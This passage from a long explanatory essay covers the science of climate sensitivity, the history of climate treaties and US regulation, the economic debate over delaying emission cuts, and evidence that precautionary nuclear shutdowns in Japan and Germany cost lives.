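Forster and colleagues put *F* at 3.93 watts per square metre. They estimated *λ* from an understanding of the feedbacks alone, putting it at 1.16 with a range of 0.51 to 1.81. The central value gives 3.4°C of warming, and the range runs from 2.2°C at the highest *λ* to 7.7°C at the lowest. Equal errors in *λ* therefore produce unequal errors in the warming, with a long tail on the dangerous side. Other evidence rules out much of that tail, and the chapter gives a 90 percent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 5°C, though it could not exclude values above 5°C.

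Scientists are still revising their estimates of climate sensitivity. Recent reconstructions of the Pliocene, a warm period that ended 2.6 million years ago, found that it was about 4°C warmer than pre-industrial times, rather than 3°C. Carbon dioxide was then close to today's level, so the higher temperature suggested a sensitivity of 4.8°C. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) argue that smaller ice sheets and different vegetation amplified the Pliocene's warmth in ways that would not apply now. After correcting for this, and for a similar effect in the last ice age, they estimate 2.8°C, with a 66 percent range of 2.4 to 3.4°C.

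Some scientists think this figure is too low. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, describe climate sensitivity as still under active debate and cite a 2025 argument by James Hansen and others for 4.5°C. At the low end, Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* reports that models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C fail to reproduce the trend in the Earth's energy balance measured by satellites from 2001 to 2023.

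### Article 3.3 and a convention without binding cuts

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992, when the estimated range for climate sensitivity was still the one Charney had given. Article 3.3 says that countries should take precautionary measures to anticipate, prevent or minimise the causes of climate change. It repeats the rule in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay, but is somewhat stronger because it also recommends action.

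The article also says that climate policies should be cost-effective, so that they bring global benefits at the lowest possible cost. This is a weaker condition than a cost-benefit test, because it requires only that a given goal be reached in the cheapest way. Since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever people emit it, the cheapest way often involves several gases, many industries and cooperation between countries.

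But the convention set no measurable goal. Its objective is to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would cause "dangerous" human interference with the climate, and the negotiators did not say what that level was. A government could therefore satisfy Article 3.3 with cheap measures that achieved very little.

The European Community wanted a binding commitment to hold industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions at their 1990 level by 2000. President George H. W. Bush's administration refused to accept targets and timetables, citing their cost and the uncertain science, and Bush signalled that he might not attend the Rio summit. A convention without the world's largest emitter would have achieved little, so the Europeans gave way. In the final text, industrialised countries agreed only to adopt policies "with the aim" of returning emissions to 1990 levels. American negotiators also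 weakened the convention's principles, including Article 3.3, by having the text describe them as guidance.

### From "no regrets" to Kyoto and Paris

At home, Bush's administration favoured a "no regrets" policy, under which the government would take only measures that were worth their cost even if the climate did not warm. More efficient appliances were a typical example. A government that follows this policy gives the climate threat no weight. Suppose a building programme costs $100, saves $90 of fuel, and has a 10 percent chance of also preventing $200 of climate damage. Its expected benefit is $110, yet the government would reject it because the fuel savings alone do not cover the cost.

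Bill Clinton's administration adopted the target of returning greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but relied mainly on voluntary programmes after Congress rejected a broad energy tax. American emissions in 2000 were about 14 percent above that level.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 replaced the aim with binding limits. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined emissions by about 5 percent from 1990 levels, on average over 2008 to 2012, and could trade allowances so that the cuts happened where they were cheapest. Developing countries had no limits. Months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any such treaty unless developing countries also made commitments for the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it.

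In March 2001 President George W. Bush told senators that he opposed Kyoto because it exempted most of the world and would harm the American economy. He also cited the incomplete state of scientific knowledge, a reason that governments should not use under Article 3.3. Canada later withdrew from the protocol without penalty when it was on course to miss its target. The countries that stayed in met their limits as a group, helped by industrial collapse in the former Soviet bloc, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

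The Paris Agreement of 2015 gave up binding limits to get nearly every country to take part. It sets a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government chooses its own target, must submit a new one every five years and must report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. The United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and has since left again, as Common Dreams' *US Youth, Climate Coalition Sue to Stop Trump EPA* notes.

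### Why governments delayed

Until the mid-1990s, an official could reasonably doubt that people had already changed the climate, though it was much harder to argue that they never would. In 1990 the IPCC reported that the warming so far was broadly consistent with climate models but could also be natural, and that scientists might need a decade or more to tell the difference. By 1995 the panel saw a "discernible" human influence, and by 2001 it thought greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

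Scientists were unsure about the size of the warming for longer than they were about its cause, but this gave governments little reason to wait. According to a study that Hausfather cites, a climate sensitivity near 2°C would extend the deadline for reaching net-zero emissions by only about a decade. Emissions also kept rising after doubt about the cause had largely gone. In 2007 the IPCC called human influence "very likely" the main cause of recent warming, but fossil carbon dioxide emissions were roughly a fifth higher in 2024 than in 2007.

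Delay was attractive whatever the science showed, because voters feel a fuel tax within weeks, while the people who benefit most from cutting emissions today are often children or not yet born. The benefits come late because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and the oceans postpone much of the warming.

Governments also had a reason to free ride, leaving the cost to others while sharing the benefit. If cutting a tonne of emissions costs $20 and prevents $50 of damage worldwide, a country that suffers 2 percent of that damage gains only $1 for the $20 it spends. It does better to let others act, although every country would be better off if all made the cut. The Senate's 1997 vote was partly a refusal to pay for cuts while competitors did not.

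### What Exxon's scientists projected

Fossil fuel companies publicly encouraged doubt about global warming, even though one of them, Exxon, had its own good evidence for it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by staff of Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. Twelve of the documents, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperatures. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, often with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

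Supran and colleagues digitized the original graphs and compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They compared both warming per decade and warming per unit of extra heating. The second comparison ensured that a good climate model would not fail because of a wrong guess about future emissions. A projection passed if its difference from the observations was within the margin of error.

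Ten of the 16 projections passed the test for warming per decade, and 12 passed the test for warming per unit of heating. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, rather than every emissions scenario in it, ten of 12 passed the first test. The study's headline figure, that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, comes from these counts. On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched those of independent scientists within the margin of error. The company's scientists had also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years.

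In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not have "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still described the main causes of climate change as uncertain. The company denies that it misled the public.

The researchers are not neutral, since two have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in these companies. Supran and colleagues also received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has opposed the company. But they declared their involvement in the lawsuits and campaigns, and anyone can check the projections against the temperature record. A more important limitation is that projections with wide margins of error pass their test more easily, and both graphs that failed the first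 test had no margins.

The study shows that Exxon's public doubts contradicted its own research, but it cannot show how much delay they caused. Charney's group and the IPCC had published similar projections, so governments did not depend on Exxon for information about global warming. If the campaign had an effect, it was to make costly policies easier to oppose, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

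### Why the ozone treaty was easier

Governments acted much faster against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), although the science was also incomplete. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted.

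When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine, air currents or the solar cycle had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The negotiators set the hole aside and relied on the general theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Aircraft were measuring the chemistry inside the hole that month, and by March 1988 an international panel had concluded that chlorine from CFCs was the main cause.

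The original Montreal Protocol required only a 50 percent cut in CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s. But it provided for regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

Several features made this easier than cutting carbon dioxide:

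- A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.
- The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join lost access to the market.
- Developing countries received ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch.
- The benefits were large enough for the United States to gain from acting alone.

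The last feature largely removed the American incentive to free ride. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1988 that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country adopted them, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. No comparable calculation was available for carbon dioxide, which came from nearly every car, factory and power station. Governments acted while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, so scientific uncertainty alone is a poor explanation for their slowness on climate change.

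### Uncertainty before courts and agencies

American law could already require regulators to limit air pollution without proof of harm. According to The Independent's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule*, the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress chose this wording in 1977, after a court had upheld limits on lead in petrol without proof that lead from cars had harmed people.

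In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that it had no power to do so and that acting would be unwise while the science was uncertain. Massachusetts and others sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency, five to four, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The majority held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. It also held that the EPA could not refuse to decide merely because some uncertainty remained. The agency could decline on scientific grounds only if the uncertainty was so profound that it could not make a reasoned judgement about the danger, and it would have to say so. Like Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the ruling limited the use of uncertainty as a reason for inaction without requiring a particular outcome.

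In its December 2009 "endangerment finding", the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare of current and future generations. Industry groups and several states challenged the finding because the agency had not specified how much warming would be dangerous. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld it, ruling that the law required a forward-looking judgement but not a precise threshold.

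The EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding on 12 February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency's argument was mainly legal, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency said that Congress never authorised it to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, and it relied on recent Supreme Court decisions that narrowed agencies' powers. This main argument does not depend on showing that greenhouse gases are safe, so better climate science would not answer it. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, examines how this reasoning may conflict with *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

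Seventeen health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states followed in March. According to Harvard EELP, they also asked the EPA to reconsider because they believed it had relied on technical analyses it produced after public comment closed. The repeal took effect on 20 April. In mid-August the court still had no schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation. The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

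Some courts outside the United States have gone further than American courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court reasoned that the state must protect its residents from a real and serious danger even if nobody can be sure how it will unfold. It also rejected the argument that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, because every country could use it to justify doing nothing.

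The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change, and the court gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The judges unanimously found that states have a duty to use due diligence, meaning appropriate care, to prevent significant harm to the climate. They treated precaution as a guide to how much care that duty requires, and said that states should not delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty. They also found that each country's target under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition. The opinion is not binding, but it means that a government can be accused of breaking international law if it uses remaining doubts as a reason to wait.

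## What climate delay cost and whether waiting was reasonable

Governments that put off cutting emissions in the 1990s did not know how sensitive the climate was or how cheap clean energy would become. Whether their delay was reasonable depends on what they could have known then, although hindsight can show which of their assumptions were wrong. Several leading economists advised a slow start, but even they recommended more action than most governments took.

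### The 1990s case for starting slowly

The economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels compared climate policy to insurance, which is worth buying only at the right price. In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (1992), they asked how much damage emission cuts would prevent and what the cuts would cost.

Richels then worked with the climate scientist Tom Wigley and the economist Jae Edmonds on when to make the cuts. The IPCC had drawn paths for stabilising carbon dioxide at various concentrations without asking whether economies could realistically follow them. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) drew new paths that reached the same concentrations but let emissions rise for longer and then fall faster. They reasoned that the final concentration depends mainly on total emissions, not on when they occur,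 and that waiting would let companies replace power stations as they wore out and use better technology when it arrived.

Manne tested the insurance idea by comparing seven models in *Climate Change*, a volume edited by Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues (1996). Each model had a normal case and a very bad one, in which the climate was unusually sensitive and each degree of warming did 7.8 times as much damage. Manne gave each of these two conditions a 5 percent chance, so the chance of both was 0.25 percent. Until just after 2020, planners in the models had to choose policies without knowing which case was true.

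The best policy until 2020 was close to the one for the normal case. In most of the models, it was a carbon tax of $5 to $10 per ton of carbon in 2000 (about $1.40 to $2.70 per ton of carbon dioxide), rising over time. If the news in 2020 was bad, the tax would have to jump above $100, and in some models above $1,000. No model's best policy held global emissions steady before 2020. Manne still warned that "Delay should not be confused with inaction", because he wanted governments to start the tax and pay for research.

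The tax starts low largely because of the odds Manne assumed. In a typical model, the right tax for 2000 was about $10 in the normal case and $100 in the bad one. Weighting these by their probabilities gives $10.23, which is only a rough guide to the best policy but shows how little the bad case counted. If the bad case had been given a probability of 20 percent, the average would have been $28.

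The date when the uncertainty would be resolved was also a guess. Gary Yohe, who had built one of the seven models, and his co-authors later wrote in *Fixing global carbon emissions* that such studies relied on arbitrary assumptions about how and when knowledge would improve. The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in 2021, but economists still disagree widely about the damage from each degree of warming, and that damage had mattered more than sensitivity in Manne's comparison.

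### Two things that people cannot undo

The economist Charles Kolstad compared two kinds of irreversibility in climate policy. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, which gives early emissions cuts an option value, but money sunk in those cuts can't be recovered, which gives waiting an option value too.

Kolstad's simulations in the 1990s suggested that sunk investment mattered more than the irreversibility of emissions. Past emissions limit later choices only if people would later want to emit less than zero. Suppose the world learns that warming is severe and that it must cut its emissions from 40 billion tonnes a year to 10 billion. Its earlier emissions have made the task harder, but it can still choose that level. If the right level were below zero, which seemed unlikely in the 1990s, the world could reach it only by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

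The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century. That is about eight years of current emissions, and nobody knows whether removal on this scale is achievable, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

Waiting for better evidence can also commit a country to investments that are costly to reverse, such as coal power stations, which can run for 40 years or more. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, noted in *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014) that early policy discourages companies from building polluting plants that are expensive to replace.

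### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

The best-known case for early action is the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government. He estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5 percent, and perhaps 20 percent, of global consumption every year, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1 percent of output a year. William Nordhaus, whose model was one of the seven that Manne compared, still preferred what he called a policy ramp, a carbon price that starts low and rises as warming gets worse and the economy grows.

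Stern and Nordhaus had much the same climate science. They differed mainly on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. Economists often calculate it as:

discount rate = *ρ* + *γg*

Here *ρ* is the yearly rate at which we discount people's wellbeing merely because they live later, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The coefficient *γ*, also used in Jones's models, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

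| | *ρ* | *γ* | *g* | Discount rate | Value today of preventing $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.70 |

Stern thought the only good reason to give future people less weight was the small chance that they would never exist. Nordhaus set his discount rate to match the returns people earn on investments. He argued that if other investments pay 5.5 percent, a society that puts its money into climate projects paying 1.4 percent leaves its descendants poorer than they could have been. Stern's defenders replied that markets reflect only the wishes of people now alive, and that no ordinary investment is sure to compensate the particular people warming harms.

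When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model, the best carbon price for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon, although the model's assumptions about the climate stayed the same. Better climate science could not have settled this tenfold difference, because it came from a judgement about how much to value the future. Stern also gave more weight than Nordhaus to extreme outcomes and to harms that have no market price, so discounting was only part of their dispute.

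Opinion has since moved towards Stern. In a survey of about 200 economists that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the median long-run discount rate was 2 percent. Nordhaus also revised his model, and by 2017 it gave a 2015 price of around $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, roughly three times what he had recommended ten years earlier.

### Quiggin's argument from surprises

In *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle* (2013), the Australian economist John Quiggin made a case for early action that does not depend on the discount rate. He asked which policy is more exposed to unpleasant surprises. Warming could have many unexpected effects, such as releasing methane from the tundra. The cost of cutting emissions is easier to predict, because economists have long experience of how people respond to higher energy prices. Quiggin estimated that cutting emissions by 90 percent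 between 2010 and 2050 would cost between 1.8 and 4.2 percent of national income, with a middle estimate of 3 percent, or about one year's economic growth.

He then compares the two mistakes. If governments cut emissions and warming turns out to be mild, they will have spent too much on alternatives, but the coal and oil will still be there to use. If governments wait and warming turns out to be severe, they will need emergency measures, such as planting forests on a huge scale or spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Quiggin guesses that these could offset at most 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide, at high cost and with side effects. A world that had stabilised at 450 parts per million could therefore get back to about 350, which many scientists considered safe, but a world that had stabilised at a higher level could not.

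Quiggin's comparison is persuasive about which mistake is worse, but he estimates the cost by assuming that governments adopt an efficient carbon price and keep it. Cruder policies cost more for each tonne of emissions they prevent, and Australia, which he cited as evidence that an efficient carbon price does little economic harm, repealed its carbon price in 2014.

### How delay uses up a carbon budget

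Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit, so scientists can estimate a budget for any temperature limit. A simplified example with illustrative figures shows what delay does to it. Suppose 400 billion tonnes remain, the world emits 40 billion a year, and emissions then fall to zero in a straight line. On a graph, future emissions form a triangle with a height of 40 and an area of 400. With a budget *B* and yearly emissions *E*, the time available is:

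*T* = 2*B*/*E* = 2 × 400/40 = 20 years

Each year of delay uses up 40 billion tonnes, which shortens the time available by two years.

| Years of delay | Budget left (billion tonnes) | Years to reach zero | Cut needed each year (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | None | Impossible |

Five years of delay therefore halve the time available and double the yearly cut required. Later years of delay increase the cut most, and extending the delay from five years to eight more than doubles the cut again.

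The real carbon budget for 1.5°C is now smaller than the one in the example. UNEP puts it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, according to Health Policy Watch. Emissions are about 40 billion tonnes a year, so to stay within the budget they would have to fall in a straight line to zero in six and a half years.

### Estimates of the cost of delay

UNEP measures delay by how fast emissions must fall to meet a temperature goal. Each year it compares current emissions with the levels in scenarios that meet the goal. UNEP (2019) reported that emissions would have to fall by 7.6 percent a year from 2020 to 2030 to get on track for 1.5°C, and by 2.7 percent a year for 2°C. If serious cuts had begun in 2010, the rates would have been 3.3 percent a year for 1.5°C and 0.7 percent for 2°C.

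The newest report, from October 2026, gives a lower rate because UNEP changed the goal. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the agency concluded that the chance to stay within about 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit "has been lost". In the new scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints the summary, gives the rate for this goal and, for comparison, the rate the stricter goal would have required from 2019.

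| UNEP report | Start of cuts | Goal | Yearly cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2010 | 1.5°C | 3.3% |
| 2019 | 2020 | 1.5°C | 7.6% |
| 2026 | 2019 | No more than 0.1°C above 1.5°C | 5.0% |
| 2026 | 2025 | Peak of 1.7–1.8°C, back to 1.5°C by 2100 | 5.7% |

The two reports used different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show that the task became easier between 2019 and 2026. In the 2026 report, after six years of delay, emissions have to fall faster to meet a weaker goal. UNEP calculates that every further five years at current emissions adds about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C.

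The Council of Economic Advisers estimated the monetary cost of delay from 106 pairs of simulations in 16 studies. Both simulations in a pair met the same climate target, but action began later in one. On average, each decade of delay raised the cost of meeting the target by about 40 percent. Delay could also mean missing the target. Using Nordhaus's damage estimates, the council calculated that warming of 3°C instead of 2°C would cost an extra 0.9 percent of world output every year.

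The 40 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Some of the models search for the cheapest path, so adding a delay could never lower their cost estimates. The estimates also varied widely, and in one study, waiting from 2010 to 2020 raised the cost of meeting a strict target by between 50 and 700 percent, depending on the model. The council left increases of 400 percent or more out of its main calculation and had no cost to record when a model could not meet the target after a delay, so its average may be too low. The council also had a policy to defend, because the Obama administration had just proposed limits on carbon from power stations.

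Its conclusions were nevertheless close to those of the economists who had favoured a slow start. In most of the simulations, the cheapest policy was a low carbon price that rose steadily, rather than years without a policy followed by a sudden, strict one. Manne's models had supported a small carbon tax by 2000. A few European countries had one by then, but most of the world's emissions carried no carbon price, and the United States has never adopted a national one. On the evidence of the 1990s, it was reasonable to start with modest cuts but much harder to justify not starting, since even economists who gave little weight to the distant future recommended a carbon price above zero.

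### Whether waiting made clean energy cheaper

One defence of delay, that clean technology would get cheaper, seems to have proved correct. Solar modules cost about 97 percent less in 2012 than in 1980, and have become much cheaper since. The price of lithium-ion battery cells fell by a similar percentage in the three decades after Sony began selling them in 1991. A country that builds a solar farm today pays a small fraction of what it would have paid in 1995.

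This supports waiting only if the price would have fallen anyway. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, a module costs about 11 percent of its original price after ten doublings (0.8^10). If production causes the fall, solar panels will not become cheap while everyone waits to buy them.

The price record alone cannot prove that growing production made panels cheaper. If total production grows by 40 percent a year, it doubles about every two years, and the 20 percent rule predicts that prices will fall by about 10 percent a year. But scientific progress unrelated to production could have produced the same yearly fall. Lower prices also raise production, because they lead people to buy more panels.

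Researchers can learn more by examining what changed in the product. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik did this in 2018 for solar modules made between 1980 and 2012. They calculated how much factors such as the amount of silicon, the efficiency of the cells and the size of the factories had each contributed to the fall in cost. Then they examined whether each improvement came from research, larger factories or practice in manufacturing. They attributed roughly 60 percent of the fall to policies that expanded the market, which gave companies a reason to build bigger plants and do their own research. They attributed much of the rest to publicly funded research. The division requires judgement, because an improvement often has several causes, but it leaves little of the fall to be explained by progress that would have happened without either kind of support.

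The history fits this estimate. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. From 2000, Germany guaranteed solar producers about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity, and charged the cost to consumers. Chinese companies then built huge factories to supply Germany and its neighbours. The German scheme was a very expensive way to cut Germany's own emissions, and its main benefit was cheaper panels for everyone else. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than expected, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026).

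Batteries give more support to the case for waiting. Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Trancik found in 2021 that research into chemistry and materials accounted for more than half of the fall in battery costs between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, and larger-scale production for about 30 percent. Demand in those years came mostly from phones and laptops, so much of this progress happened without climate policy. Subsidies for electric cars, especially in China, became a major influence only later.

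Most of the 1990s models assumed that clean technology would improve at a fixed rate whatever governments did, so they could not show that early purchases would lower later prices. Nakićenović and his co-editors acknowledged in 1996 that it had been very difficult to make technological progress respond to policy in such models. The assumption favoured waiting, because better technology arrived on schedule in the models at no cost. Even without being able to predict how far solar prices would fall, a government of the time could have known that its advisers' models left out one of the main benefits of starting early.

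Waiting made action cheaper for a single country, because other countries paid for the early solar panels, but not for the world as a whole. Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and stores it underground, may show what happens to a technology without steady buyers. Many of the models that the Council of Economic Advisers reviewed assumed it would become widely available, but few governments made it worth building, and it remains rare and expensive. It may also be harder to improve than solar power, because each plant is a large, custom-built project, whereas solar manufacturers can make millions of identical panels and learn from every batch.

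## What precaution cost in nuclear power

Climate policy shows that acting too late can harm a society, but nuclear power offers evidence that too much precaution can too. Governments have closed safe reactors as a precaution, and people have died as a result.

### Elster's maximin argument

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin to energy policy in *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979) and again in a 1983 book. He argued that maximin favoured fossil fuels because their worst outcome was less bad than that of nuclear power. As Sunstein explains, Elster limited the rule to options with the same best outcome. For such options, he thought it rational to act as if the worst were bound to happen when nobody knows the probabilities.

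Sunstein thinks Elster's logic has held up very well but his example looks badly out of date. Elster wrote that sun, wind and water were too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein asks what probability judgement that sentence implied, since Elster was supposed to be reasoning without probabilities.

Elster's own condition is also a problem. The best outcomes differ, because a coal-fired power station pollutes the air even when it works perfectly, while a reactor releases very little. The worst outcomes are also hard to rank. If those for fossil fuels include the extreme warming that worried Weitzman, maximin could favour reactors.

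### The Fukushima accident and evacuation

On 11 March 2011, the fourth-largest earthquake on record sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant in north-east Japan. The water disabled the backup generators, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres.

TEPCO had neglected warnings about tsunamis at Fukushima. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a large tsunami could strike anywhere along that coast. In 2008 TEPCO's staff used the forecast to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. In 2012 a parliamentary commission called the accident man-made. Japanese courts later acquitted former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because they doubted that the 2002 forecast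 was reliable enough to require shutting the plant. But the warning, though unproven, was serious and plausible enough to justify cheaper measures than a shutdown, such as watertight doors and generators on higher ground.

About 160,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima nuclear accident, some under orders and some by choice. Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 hospital patients died during or soon after a rushed evacuation. Other evacuees died over the following years because moving disrupted their care and worsened their illnesses.

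Japan records a "disaster-related death" when local officials find that a disaster killed someone indirectly, for example through the strain of living in a shelter. Fukushima prefecture has recorded more than 2,300. Some of these people would have died even without the nuclear accident, because the earthquake and tsunami also drove people from their homes. But neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed roughly six times as many people directly, has recorded only about 930.

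Nobody can count radiation deaths in the same way, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson projected in 2012 that the release would eventually kill about 130 people, with a range of 15 to 1,100. They calculated that the evacuation had prevented at most 245 deaths. The UN's scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it had found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation. The Japanese government has accepted one plant worker's fatal lung cancer as radiation-related for compensation purposes.

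The evacuation therefore probably killed several times as many people as it saved. Officials could not have known this in the first days, when they did not know how much more radioactive material would escape. One worst-case study for the prime minister considered people leaving areas up to 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo. The wind happened to carry most of the release out to sea. Officials are easier to fault for moving frail patients without medical support and for keeping many people away long after measurements showed low doses.

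### Electricity prices and winter deaths in Japan

By May 2012 every Japanese reactor had stopped. Before the Fukushima accident, reactors had supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity. Power companies replaced that power mostly by burning imported fossil fuels, which cost more.

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated how the higher electricity prices affected people's health. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power, by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but only 15 percent in Chugoku, which had used little of it. The study compared prices, electricity use and deaths in 21 cities from 2007 to 2014 to see whether cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive.

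Households cut their electricity use a month or two after each price rise, especially in winter, when most Japanese homes rely on electricity for heating. The study attributed at least 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. Those cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so the same effect across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths.

| Cause | Estimated deaths |
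|---|---|
| Radiation, projected over people's lifetimes | 130 (range 15–1,100) |
| Evacuation, as counted by Neidell and colleagues | 1,232 |
| All disaster-related deaths in Fukushima prefecture | More than 2,300 |
| Higher electricity prices, 21 cities, 2011–2014 | At least 1,280 |
| Higher electricity prices, extrapolated to all of Japan | More than 4,500 |

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of their research, Neidell and his co-authors concluded that stopping nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That conclusion depends on extrapolating to the whole country, because their estimate before extrapolation, 1,280 deaths, is slightly less than the 1,362 they attribute to radiation and evacuation. The national figure is larger than the accident's toll even using the official count of disaster-related deaths and the top of the range for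 radiation deaths.

The study's estimate could be too high or too low. Oil prices were high in 2012 for reasons unrelated to Fukushima, which may explain part of the increase in electricity prices, but the estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in 2023 that official energy-saving campaigns after the accident also increased deaths in very hot weather, because people used less air conditioning. The government could have reduced the harm by helping vulnerable people pay for heating and cooling, so the deaths resulted from both the shutdown and how Japan managed it.

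### Germany's phase-out

Germany had 17 reactors in early 2011. After Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government closed eight and set dates for closing the rest, and the last three shut in April 2023. Members of an ethics commission the government had appointed disagreed about whether anyone could weigh a nuclear catastrophe against other risks, but they agreed on a phase-out because they believed less dangerous energy sources could replace the reactors within a decade.

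In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power-station records and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution.

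These figures are lower than those in the working paper that first attracted attention. The earlier version estimated the cost at $12.2 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. Air pollution accounted for $8.7 billion of that and for the 1,100 deaths.

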